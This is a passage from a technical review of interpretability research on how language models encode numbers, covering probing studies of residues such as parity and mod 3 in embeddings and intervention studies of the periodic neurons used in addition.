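Both standards can make almost any error look rational, given a suitable penalty for computation or a suitable environment. Suppose that a model ignores the last digit on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites near 10,000. Using the last digit would raise accuracy from 50% to about 84%, so ignoring it is optimal only if the penalty for using it exceeds about a third of the value of a correct answer. Anyone could defend the model by assuming such a penalty, so the defence supports the model only if the penalty comes from separate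 evidence, gathered before anyone looks at the errors.

Some of this evidence is available for language models. A forward pass runs through every layer whatever the question, so a model that has already computed a residue saves no time by leaving it out of the answer. Any plausible drawback to using the residue would have to come from training, for example if learning to use it took up capacity that was more valuable elsewhere. If the model reliably answers "odd" or "even" about the same numbers, it is hard to argue that parity took too much computation.

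### What one forward pass can compute

Whether a reasoner can be blamed for a guess also depends on what it could have computed. If a forward pass is like a circuit of fixed depth, the relevant class of circuits is TC⁰. These circuits include threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on, and their total number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that division is in a version of TC⁰ where a very simple program can describe the circuits. Their 2014 *Corrigendum to "Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication"* withdrew part of a corollary but not this main theorem. Checking whether one given number divides another therefore doesn't need more sequential steps as the numbers get longer. The theorem shows that suitable circuits exist, but it doesn't guarantee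 that a particular model has enough layers for one or that training produces it.

No one has proved whether primality lies in TC⁰. The polynomial-time test doesn't settle the question, because its steps may have to run one after another. So even if one accepts the comparison with these circuits, there is no proof that a forward pass cannot test primality.

For numbers of a fixed size, testing primality takes a wide circuit rather than a deep one, because the circuit can try every possible prime divisor in parallel and then check whether any of them divides the number. Numbers below 10,000 need only 25 divisors, but ten-digit numbers need 9,592 and twenty-digit numbers need about 455 million, so the method soon becomes impractical. A model's fixed number of layers therefore does little to excuse a wrong answer about 4,327, and whether the answer is reasonable depends on how well it uses what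 the model did learn.

### Five tests

None of these accounts is enough by itself to grade a model's immediate answers, but a tester can combine them into five tests: relevance, calibration, coherence, revision and stability.

Relevance requires answers to depend on cues that bear on the question. When a model judges whether 4,327 and 4,329 are prime, the digit sum should affect its answers, because the rise from 16 to 18 shows that 4,329 is a multiple of 3. The change in the last digit from 7 to 9 should not matter in itself, since primes can end in either digit. A model that favours numbers ending in 7 because they look prime fails this test even when its answer is right. Showing that a model relies on a relevant cue requires an intervention.

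A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, but matching them only on average is too easy. A model that gives every number near 10,000 a 10.9% chance of being prime is calibrated on average, but its estimate is too high for every even number and half what it should be for odd numbers. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, and a model that can recognise parity could predict these errors. A tester should therefore check calibration separately within each residue class that the model can recognise, using the base rate in the test set.

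Checking whether a model's probabilities are coherent doesn't require knowing whether the number is prime. No number above 3 is both prime and a multiple of 3, so the probabilities of these two claims must add up to no more than 1. Suppose a model gives each claim 60%. A trader can sell one share in each for a total of $1.20 and will owe at most $1, making at least 20 cents whatever the number is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to respect such relations, often long before it can determine whether the individual claims are true. If a model gives only yes/no answers, the test is whether it ever answers "yes" to both questions about the same number.

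As a model does more computation, its probabilities should move towards the truth on average. Its probability that 4,321 is prime should fall to zero when it finds the factor 29, and its probability that 4,327 is prime should reach 100% when it has ruled out all eighteen primes up to 61. Before testing for divisibility by 7, a reasoner that gives each number a 45% chance of being prime should expect one number in seven to drop to zero and the other six to rise to about 52%, which keeps the average at 45%. If a model's probabilities rise on average after more work, its first guesses were too low, and it could have corrected them in advance. Testing for this takes many numbers, since any one revision may go the wrong way by chance.

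Stability concerns different ways of writing the same number. The strings 4323 and 4,323 and the words "four thousand three hundred and twenty-three" have the same residues, so the answers should agree. One of the example traders in *Logical Induction* compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The same strategy would profit from a model that gave different probabilities for 4323 and 4,323. Confidence can still reasonably differ if one notation makes the question take more work. A model may be less sure about the parity of 15414 in base 7 than about that of 4,323, but it shouldn't confidently call the first even and the second odd, because they are the same number.

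## Probing studies: which residues can be read from a model's internal states

A model can use the last digit of 4,323 to call it odd only if its internal states carry that digit in a form that later layers can read. Fu and colleagues report the broadest set of probing results. They probed eight existing models for the residues modulo every number from 2 to 10, then trained small models to find out where readable residues come from.

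### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues compute the frequency spectrum from the embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(N − 1), where N is 1,000 for a model with one token for every number up to 999. For each frequency ν they calculate

F_ν = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) × exp(−2πiνn),

with the sum running over all n. The squared length of F_ν is the power at that frequency. A pattern that repeats every T numbers can have power at 1/T and at the multiples 2/T, 3/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T, and Φ_T is the total over all of these.

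The total Φ_T equals N times the mean squared distance between each residue class's average embedding and the overall average. So high power at period 10 means that the average embedding of numbers ending in 3 is far from that of numbers ending in, say, 8. It does not measure how widely the embeddings of individual numbers ending in 3 scatter around their average, and a probe needs that scatter to be small in at least some directions.

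If Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide and, according to the theorem, no linear probe can beat chance. This is true of logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues use as their probe, because its best fit is to ignore the embedding. But a straight boundary chosen another way can still beat chance. For example, if three even numbers sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and three odd numbers sit at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, but calling everything below zero "even" and everything above it "odd" classifies four of the six correctly.

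To show that power at period T is not sufficient, they use the construction described earlier for last digits, which in general form is

e(n) = A(n mod T) + B⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. The variance between the class averages is A²(T² − 1)/12 whatever B is, or about 206 for the earlier values T = 10 and A = 5. The variance within each class grows with the square of B, from 0.75 when B is 0.03 to about 2.1 million when B is 50.

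Once B exceeds 9A, the thousand points lie along the line in counting order, so their last digits run from 0 to 9 over and over. A linear probe with ten classes cuts a line into at most ten stretches and gives each stretch one label. Each run of ten digits contributes one correct answer, and each of the nine cuts adds at most one more. The probe therefore gets at most 109 of 1,000 numbers right, a κ of 1%.

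The proof concerns how much power there is at period 10, though, not whether the spectrum peaks there. With A = 5 and B = 50, the construction reduces to e(n) = 5n, an ordinary number line. It has as much power at period 10 as ten tidy clusters do, but its spectrum slopes down smoothly without a spike. With B = 31, there is still a peak at period 10, about 2.6 times as high as its neighbours, and the probe is still close to chance.

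The LSTM therefore provides better evidence than the theorem does that a prominent spike can be misleading. Fu and colleagues trained it on the same text as a transformer of roughly similar size. The LSTM had more power at period 10, but probes on it stayed near chance for every modulus, while probes on the transformer reached a κ of 96% for parity and 85% for the last digit. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as transformers do, raised κ to 85% for parity and 39% for the last digit. The training text evidently contained enough information to learn the residues, but the original LSTM did not represent them in a form the probes could read.

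### Residues in the embeddings of eight models

Fu and colleagues probed the existing models' embeddings of single-token numbers and tested each probe on numbers it hadn't seen in training. Testing on unseen numbers matters because embeddings often have more than a thousand coordinates, enough for a linear probe to fit any labelling of a thousand numbers, even a random one.

The table gives κ in percent. The first three moduli divide 10, the next two are higher powers of 2, and the last three are coprime to 10.

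| Model | Parameters | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
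| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

Probes can read parity, the residue modulo 5 and the last digit almost perfectly in all eight models, including the smallest GPT-2. Models with three-digit tokens have to learn each token's last digit from text, so this result isn't trivial for them.

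Probe accuracy varies most for residues modulo 3, from chance in both GPT-2 models to 99.8% in Llama-3-8B. Size explains only part of this variation, since Mamba-2.8B reaches 99.4% and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is more than twice as large, reaches only 48.5%. Probes can read the residue modulo 7 only in DeepSeek-V3. It is by far the largest model in the table, but it also differs from the others in training data and design, so size alone may not explain the result.

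The negative values mean a probe did worse than guessing. GPT-2 XL's κ of −12.8% for the modulus 7 corresponds to an accuracy of 3%, compared with 14% for guessing. A likely reason is that embeddings place numbers of similar size or with similar digits close together. A probe that predicts 323's residue modulo 7 from those of 322, 324, 313 and 333 will get it wrong, because none of those numbers has the same residue as 323.

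A seven-way probe can detect a model that separates only the multiples of 7, the one class that matters for primality. If a direction in the embeddings cleanly marked those multiples, the probe would classify that seventh of the numbers correctly, and guessing among the other six classes would bring κ to about 17%. Six of the eight models score below zero, so their embeddings almost certainly contain no such direction. For the modulus 3, the same calculation gives 50%, close to Falcon-Mamba-7B's score. That model may recognise multiples of 3 without distinguishing remainders 1 and 2, though an imprecise encoding of all three classes would produce the same score.

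### Numbers with more than one token

The number 4,323 is too long for one token in these models, so its residues can't already be stored in a single embedding. Fu and colleagues extended the test to numbers up to 999,999 by probing the hidden state at the last token, halfway through the layers. They tested all eight models except DeepSeek-V3. For the moduli 2, 5 and 10, κ was at least 97.7% in every model tested, and for 100 it was at least 96.3%. For 7 it was between −1.8% and 2.7%.

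They describe this as a harder test because the last token doesn't determine the number. But the last token is enough to determine the residue for most of these moduli. It always contains the last digit, and in Llama, which splits a six-digit number into two three-digit tokens, it fixes the residue modulo 100 and even 1,000. High scores for these moduli show that the model still retains the last token's digits halfway through, but it may not be combining tokens.

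Finding a number's residue modulo 7 requires combining the residues of its parts. Since 1,000 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7, the residue of 432,323 is 6 times that of 432 plus that of 323, reduced modulo 7. The seven models have no readable residues for the parts, so the lack of one for the whole number is unsurprising. DeepSeek-V3 does have them for the parts, so testing it would have shown whether a model can combine them.

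The results for longer numbers also leave out modulus 3, the most useful addition to the last digit for judging primality. A number's residue modulo 3 can be found by adding its tokens' residues, just as it can by adding its digits, however the tokenizer splits the number. Probes can read single tokens' residues modulo 3 almost perfectly from Llama-3-8B and Mamba-2.8B, so these models would only have to add them. The probes don't show whether they do.

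### Where readable residues come from

To find the source of spikes and readable residues, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on roughly ten billion tokens of educational web text. They kept the design fixed and removed different kinds of information from the text. In some runs, they limited the model's context to a few tokens or a few numbers at a time. In another, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a sequence of numbers from other documents, which kept the sequences realistic but removed their connection to the surrounding words. In the most extreme version, they replaced every number with a random draw, preserving only how often each number occurs overall.

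| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8% |
| Numbers redrawn at random | about chance |

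The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived all of these changes, even the random redrawing. Overall frequency is therefore enough to produce a spike. Making residues readable takes more than frequency, and seems to draw on several sources. A model never given two numbers together still reached 45%, so the words around a number carry information about its last digit. For example, words about prices may suggest an ending of 99, and words about estimates an ending of 0. Access to other numbers and to a longer stretch of text each raised the score.

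The training method matters too. With the same text and design, the transformer reached 85.4% when the optimizer, which adjusts the model's weights during training, was Muon, and 72.1% when it was the more common AdamW. Word2vec, an older method of making word embeddings, reached 29.3% on the same text.

A model can also learn residues from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. When two tokens add up to more than 999, the model has to carry, so 700 + 600 leaves 300 in that position. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. Circular features suit this task because they turn addition into rotation, which wraps around automatically. The models developed sharp spikes and almost perfectly readable residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 with either optimizer.

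This didn't happen when every number and every sum fitted in one token. Sums below 1,000 never wrap around, so the training examples are equally compatible with addition modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111. The spectra differed from run to run, and probes stayed near chance. A separate comparison on six-digit addition isolated the effect of the tokenizer. The model learned the usual residues with three-digit tokens, but none of them when most six-digit numbers had a single token each.

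Fu and colleagues also trained models on addition in other bases. In base 15, the residues modulo 3, 5 and 15 were perfectly readable, instead of those modulo 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods, and probes recovered no residues, not even parity. They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a model split a digit sum into two smaller, independent problems when the base is a product of two coprime numbers, as 10 and 15 are but 16 = 2⁴ is not. This explanation fits the results, but three bases are too few to establish it. Parity can be read from the last digit in base 16 just as in base 10, so one might have expected a model to learn it there too. Training models in bases 8 and 9, which are also powers of a prime, and in 6 and 12, which aren't, would be a fairer test.

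### Are readable residues an artifact?

The spikes could almost be called spurious, since number frequencies alone produce them. The readable residues are harder to dismiss. Notation and tokenization influence which residues a model learns, but a model that has learned to extract the last digit has still learned something true about the number. The base-15 run shows that transformers have no inherent trouble with the modulus 3, so the weakness at 3 in many ordinary models probably comes from reading and writing in base 10.

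Base 10 doesn't explain Llama-3-8B's residue modulo 3 or DeepSeek-V3's residue modulo 7. Addition with three-digit tokens encourages residues for divisors of 1,000, and neither 3 nor 7 is one, so these residues must have another source. It could be text about dozens, hours, weeks and multiplication tables, but no experiment has tested this.

### Remainders or copied digits

A feature with period 10 might just be a copy of the last digit. A number's last digit is also its remainder on division by 10, so no probe can be used to determine which of the two a model represents.

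Before these studies of separability, Levy and Geva argued that models store numbers digit by digit. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers and gets the sum wrong, it is usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. If the correct sum is 833, an answer of 823 looks like a misread digit, whereas a model that worked with approximate sizes should produce errors like 831 or 834.

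They then trained *circular probes*, one for each digit of the number, which map a hidden state to a point on a circle and read the digit from its angle. On numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered all digits correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. When they repeated this with the numbers' digits in other bases, accuracy was 67% and 72% for base 5, and 16% or less for every other base.

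Unlike κ for a single residue, these figures count a number as correct only if all its digits are. A number near 2,000 has eleven binary digits, so a probe with about 85% accuracy on each would be expected to get all of them right 16% of the time. The low score for base 2 therefore does not mean that the probe failed to find parity.

The significance of such a result depends on the tokenizer. Mistral has one token per digit, so the state at the end of a number starts out as the embedding of its last digit, and reading that digit back shows little more than that the information is still there. Llama encodes "323" as a single token, so it has to learn which digits the token contains. Levy and Geva also applied the Llama probes to the words "zero" to "fifty", without training them on words, and got 68.6% right at the best layer. The set is small and picking the best layer biases the accuracy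 upward, but the result suggests that the feature isn't tied to the written digit.

A copy of a number's last digit is enough to determine parity and divisibility by 5, but not divisibility by 3 or 7, so the columns for 3 and 7 in the table of eight models are better evidence of arithmetic knowledge. Even in those columns, a readable residue could reflect memorized facts about a thousand tokens, which would give the model no way to handle 4,323.

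### When a probe finds nothing

When a probe scores near chance, the information may still be present in a form that kind of probe cannot read. For example, in the small transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on the original text, probes reached a κ of 85.4% for the last digit but only 63.5% for the residue modulo 5, although the last digit determines that residue. Reducing the last-digit probe's answers modulo 5 would give a κ of at least 84%. The direct probe probably does worse because it must put digits such as 2 and 7 in the same class, and these lie on opposite sides of the period-10 circle.

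Researchers long had trouble reading a number's exact value from a model. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, attributed this to the probes. Their probe compresses an embedding to 100 values and compares these with sine and cosine waves evaluated at every candidate number from 0 to 999. Because the waves are defined for all candidates, the probe can identify numbers missing from its training set, and it did so almost perfectly for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried. Its accuracy fell to zero on the controls, which were random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

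A linear probe doesn't find the residue modulo 7 in Llama's embeddings, but the embeddings still determine it because they encode the number's exact value. Later layers could in principle calculate the residue from that value, but it isn't ready to use when the model must answer immediately.

The wave-based probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little wave-like structure, even though the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe could not recover the first digit of a model's own answer to three-digit additions at any layer, but the model then wrote that digit.

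Whether a probe works also depends on the text around the number. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on bare arithmetic prompts with probes trained on ordinary sentences about dates, medicine, cooking and sums. The probes trained on sentences worked in both settings, while those trained on arithmetic prompts worked only on arithmetic. So a feature found in prompts like "375 + 0 =" may look different when the same model reads "Is 375 divisible by 3?". But a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the other layers, so the representation doesn't seem to change much between the first layer and the last.

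### Residues of sums and longer numbers

Answering whether 1,846 + 2,477 is even requires the parity of a number that isn't written in the question. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) looked for residues of this kind. They start from Saul Kripke's argument, drawn from Wittgenstein, that someone's past additions never establish which rule they were following, because those additions also fit a rule that departs from addition for larger numbers. Similarly, a model's success on short numbers doesn't show what it will do with longer ones.

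Researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on addition. They trained one on ordinary text. For the other, they added periodic features of each number to its token embeddings and extra training targets about digits and carries. They then trained linear probes on 9,000 pairs of numbers up to 999 and tested them on 3,000 other pairs.

| What the probe reads | Chance | Plain version | With numerical training |
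|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first number | 10% | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Last digit of the second number | 10% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Sum modulo 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| Sum modulo 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| Sum modulo 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Sum modulo 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

In the plain version, a linear probe can read both last digits but not their sum. The cosine of a sum of two angles is cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a linear probe cannot multiply features. The model has to do the addition before a probe can read the result.

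Still, the plain version got 94% of sums right for numbers of up to 15 digits, the longest in its training. For sums of four or more digits, it can compute the last digit at a later token. But about half of the probed pairs add up to less than 1,000, and Llama writes each of those sums as one token. If the model answers these correctly, it computes the last digit within a single forward pass, and the probe doesn't detect it.

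Numerical training made the residues of the sum far easier to read, but the model still failed on longer numbers. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 26.7% on numbers one or two digits beyond the trained length, but was 0.1% at three or four digits beyond. Barman and colleagues conclude that better access to numerical information is not enough for stable addition at greater lengths. They add that their probes don't separate trouble with representing long numbers from trouble with adding them. The probes also covered only numbers of up to three digits, while the failures begin at sixteen digits, so the residues may have stopped being readable at the length where the model began to fail.

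### Indirect evidence that models use residues

One fine-tuning experiment gives some indirect evidence that models use the residues that probes can read. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned both the small transformer trained on the original text and the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers on six- and nine-digit addition. The model trained on the original text, which had readable residues, learned much faster.

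But randomly redrawing the numbers destroyed everything else a model could learn about them from the text, such as which are large and which tend to occur together. Any of these differences may explain why one model learned faster. And the task was addition, so the result doesn't show whether a model uses residues when asked whether 4,323 is prime.

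## Intervention studies: whether models compute with periodic features

Researchers have intervened on models, mostly during addition, to test whether the models use the residues that probes can read. The results are good evidence that models compute sums with periodic features. Whether the same features produce answers such as "even" or "prime" is a separate question.

### Early evidence from addition

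In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues proposed that language models add using two kinds of Fourier feature. Low-frequency features, which have long periods, change slowly from one number to the next, so they give a sum's approximate size. High-frequency features, which have short periods, give its residues. A model benefits from having both. For example, the sums 13 and 14 are only 3.6° apart on a circle of period 100, so a small error could turn one into the other, but a period-2 feature puts them at opposite ends of a line.

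In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled numbers as a line combined with several circles and proposed that language models add by rotating around those circles, a procedure known as the Clock algorithm. On the period-10 circle, 7 lies at 252° and 6 at 216°. Their angles add up to 468°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 108°, the position of 3, which is the last digit of 7 + 6 = 13.

Researchers at Anthropic described a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku the same year. One pathway in the model estimates a sum and another produces its last digit. Together they can determine the answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit. If the first pathway places 347 + 231 between 573 and 582 and the second gives a last digit of 8, the sum must be 578.

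### Residues in a "bag of heuristics"

Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on arithmetic, so those models may have learned a method that ordinary language models lack. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models without this fine-tuning: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They looked at individual *neurons*, the units of a multilayer perceptron. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by an activation that depends on the input.

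Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter for a problem such as "226 − 68 =" by replacing one neuron's activation at a time with its value from a different problem and measuring how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the later half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of the neurons to at least one simple pattern and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". Some neurons are active when the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180, some when a number contains certain digits, and some when a number or the result has a certain residue. Each neuron makes a set of possible answers slightly more likely, and the correct answer gets the highest score because many neurons add to it.

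The residue neurons covered the moduli 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15, with 10 counted among the digit patterns. No neuron matched 12, 14 or any modulus from 16 upwards. One neuron that matters for subtraction matched results divisible by 8. The ten numbers that its output vector promotes most, which include 192, 336 and 608, are all multiples of 16. The last digit alone doesn't determine whether a number is divisible by 8, since 192 and 182 both end in 2 but only 192 is divisible by 8.

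The matching rule was much more lenient for small moduli than for large ones. For each pattern, Nikankin and colleagues listed the problems that fit it, took the same number of problems that most activated the neuron, and required the two lists to overlap by at least 60%. For parity, each list contains half of all problems, so two unrelated lists would overlap by about 50%, compared with only 9% for a residue modulo 11. A neuron with a weak preference for even numbers could therefore count as a parity neuron, but a neuron would need a strong preference for one residue modulo 11 to match that pattern.

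They then tested whether the patterns affect the model's accuracy. For each pattern, they set the matching neurons to zero and retested the model on problems that fit the pattern and problems that didn't. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on the others fell by less. For example, zeroing the neurons for an even first number should reduce accuracy on "226 − 68 =" more than on "227 − 68 =". The average covers ranges and digit patterns as well as residues, so it doesn't show how much residues contribute on their own. It also understates the combined effect of all the pattern neurons, because when one kind is zeroed, the others still contribute to the right answer.

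### Digits or heuristics

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer, which would make the process more orderly than a bag of heuristics. They identified each group by finding neurons whose activations depend on the digits in one position, then copied that group's activations from one problem into another. For example, copying the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

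The table gives the percentage of 200 trials in which the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number.

| Model | Addition: units | tens | hundreds | Subtraction: units | tens | hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

The changes mostly stayed within the intended digit. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group in Llama 3 8B's additions, the probability of the intended answer rose by 30.9 percentage points, while that of the answer with both the units and the tens replaced rose by 10.6. These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because each group was reported at the selection threshold that worked best. Copying a group also changes far more than a single periodic feature, since an average of 60.3% of the neurons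 in a Llama 3 8B layer belonged to one of the groups.

A test with carrying suggests that the units group holds a residue. Baeumel and colleagues copied it from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the group also held the carry, the answer should become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The group apparently supplies 12 mod 10, which is 2, and the model handles the carried ten elsewhere.

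They suggest that many of the heuristic neurons are parts of these digit groups. For example, a neuron for results that leave remainder 4 when divided by 5 would be a units neuron, since such results end in 4 or 9, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 would be a hundreds neuron. In a check they describe as small and preliminary, they plotted the activations of the neurons most sensitive to each digit and found a parity neuron in the units group and a neuron for 900 to 999 in the hundreds group, as expected.

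For the moduli 2, 5 and 10, the two accounts hardly conflict, because the units digit determines the residue. The moduli 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 are harder to fit into separate digit groups. Whether 578 is a multiple of 3 depends on all three digits, so no group that handles one digit can determine it. If the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues matched to these moduli really respond to the residue, then the model computes something about its answer that digit-by-digit addition doesn't need. When Nikankin and colleagues set neurons to zero one pattern at a time, accuracy fell by 29 points on average, but this doesn't show how much the neurons for these moduli contribute.

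### One adding mechanism for numbers, months and hours

Feucht and colleagues isolated much smaller parts of a model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B additions of numbers up to 100, along with questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour time. For each kind of question, they searched for a few directions in the hidden state that carry the answer, so that replacing only the values along those directions with values from another question makes the model give the other question's answer. After layer 18 of 32, 8 directions out of 4,096 were enough in 85% of tests for months and 98% for weekdays, while 16 directions were enough in 94% of tests for hours and 97% for addition.

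They then copied the contents of these directions from one kind of question to another. When they copied them from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, it output the expected sum or that sum plus 100 in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. So at layer 18 the model represents the sum but has not yet reduced it modulo 12.

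The same method can locate some of the model's mistakes. For month questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", copying into an addition problem still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, which in this example means converting 30 into June.

#### Twenty-eight neurons

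Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, write strongly to the directions that carry the answer to an addition. All but one of the neurons that do the same for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28. Feucht and colleagues measured the model's accuracy after zeroing the 28 neurons, after zeroing all the others in the layer, and after reversing the signs of the 28. For the calendar and clock questions, the table covers steps of up to one full cycle.

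| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons zeroed | All others zeroed | 28 neurons reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |

Removing these 28 neurons lowers the addition score by 70 points, while removing more than 14,000 others lowers it by 8. Removing 28 neurons picked at random would therefore be very unlikely to have a similar effect.

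The neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In the period-5 group, each neuron's activation repeats each time the sum increases by 5, and the neuron writes to directions that also have period 5. For a given question, the outputs of a group's neurons add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that group's circle. Reversing the signs turns each group's vector by half a circle, which corresponds to a shift of 1 for period 2, 5 for period 10 and 10 for period 20. No single sum fits all of these shifts, which may be why reversal does more damage than removal.

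Llama's neurons suit this task because adding angles requires products of cosines and sines, and each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from the hidden state. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the step. For example, one period-5 neuron multiplies a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 by a signal for steps that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5.

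The period-2 group has two neurons, and removing them gives the most direct evidence about parity in any of these studies. When Feucht and colleagues set both to zero, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the wrong parity. So the model uses a parity feature to choose between adjacent answers. But the neurons are not simple parity detectors. One is active when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other only when both numbers are even, although two odd numbers also have an even sum.

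#### Steering by setting the phase

Feucht and colleagues also changed the periodic features directly. They trained probes on additions to find a cosine and a sine direction for every period up to 150, and could reliably recover the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To steer the model towards a sum m, they set its coordinates on each chosen circle to

α × r × (cos(2πm/T), sin(2πm/T)),

where r is the original distance from the centre and α is a scaling factor. For "four months after March", the original sum is 7. Setting the features to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

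On average, this moved probability to the intended answer in all four tasks, although the probes had been trained only on additions. But it required α = 10, which made the features ten times their normal strength. The results also varied between questions, as steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues conclude that the features at layer 18 may not fully override what the model computes afterwards. An effect at ten times the usual strength shows that later layers respond to the feature, but not how much they normally rely on it.

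The weekday results are weaker than the others because it isn't clear which number the model assigns to each day. The copying results fitted best with Monday as 5, but the steering results fitted best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that this is messy. Choosing the best of seven numberings also makes a good fit easier to find.

#### Poor performance on explicit remainders

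Llama-3.1-8B can often answer the month questions, but it did poorly when Feucht and colleagues asked directly for "(a + b) mod k". Across 1,000 questions with moduli from 2 to 100, accuracy was low for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they limited the sums to the same range as in the weekday, month and hour questions, accuracy was lower than on those questions.

The model may not be calculating remainders in the month questions either. It was right every time when the sum was at most 12, but only 68% of the time for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. A procedure that repeatedly subtracts 12 would need more steps for larger sums, but larger sums would be no harder for a procedure based on a circle of twelve months. The results would also make sense if the model had learned which month goes with each number and had seen the larger numbers less often. Feucht and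 colleagues did not investigate how the model converts sums to months.

This matters for divisibility questions because a model can represent a sum and convert it to the right month without being able to output its remainder when prompted.

### From symbols to words and code

Asking the same question in another form can show how widely a model uses a feature. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They selected the most important neurons for each form and looked for those that appeared in all three lists. The overlap was greatest when they kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons sharply reduced the model's support for the correct answer, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

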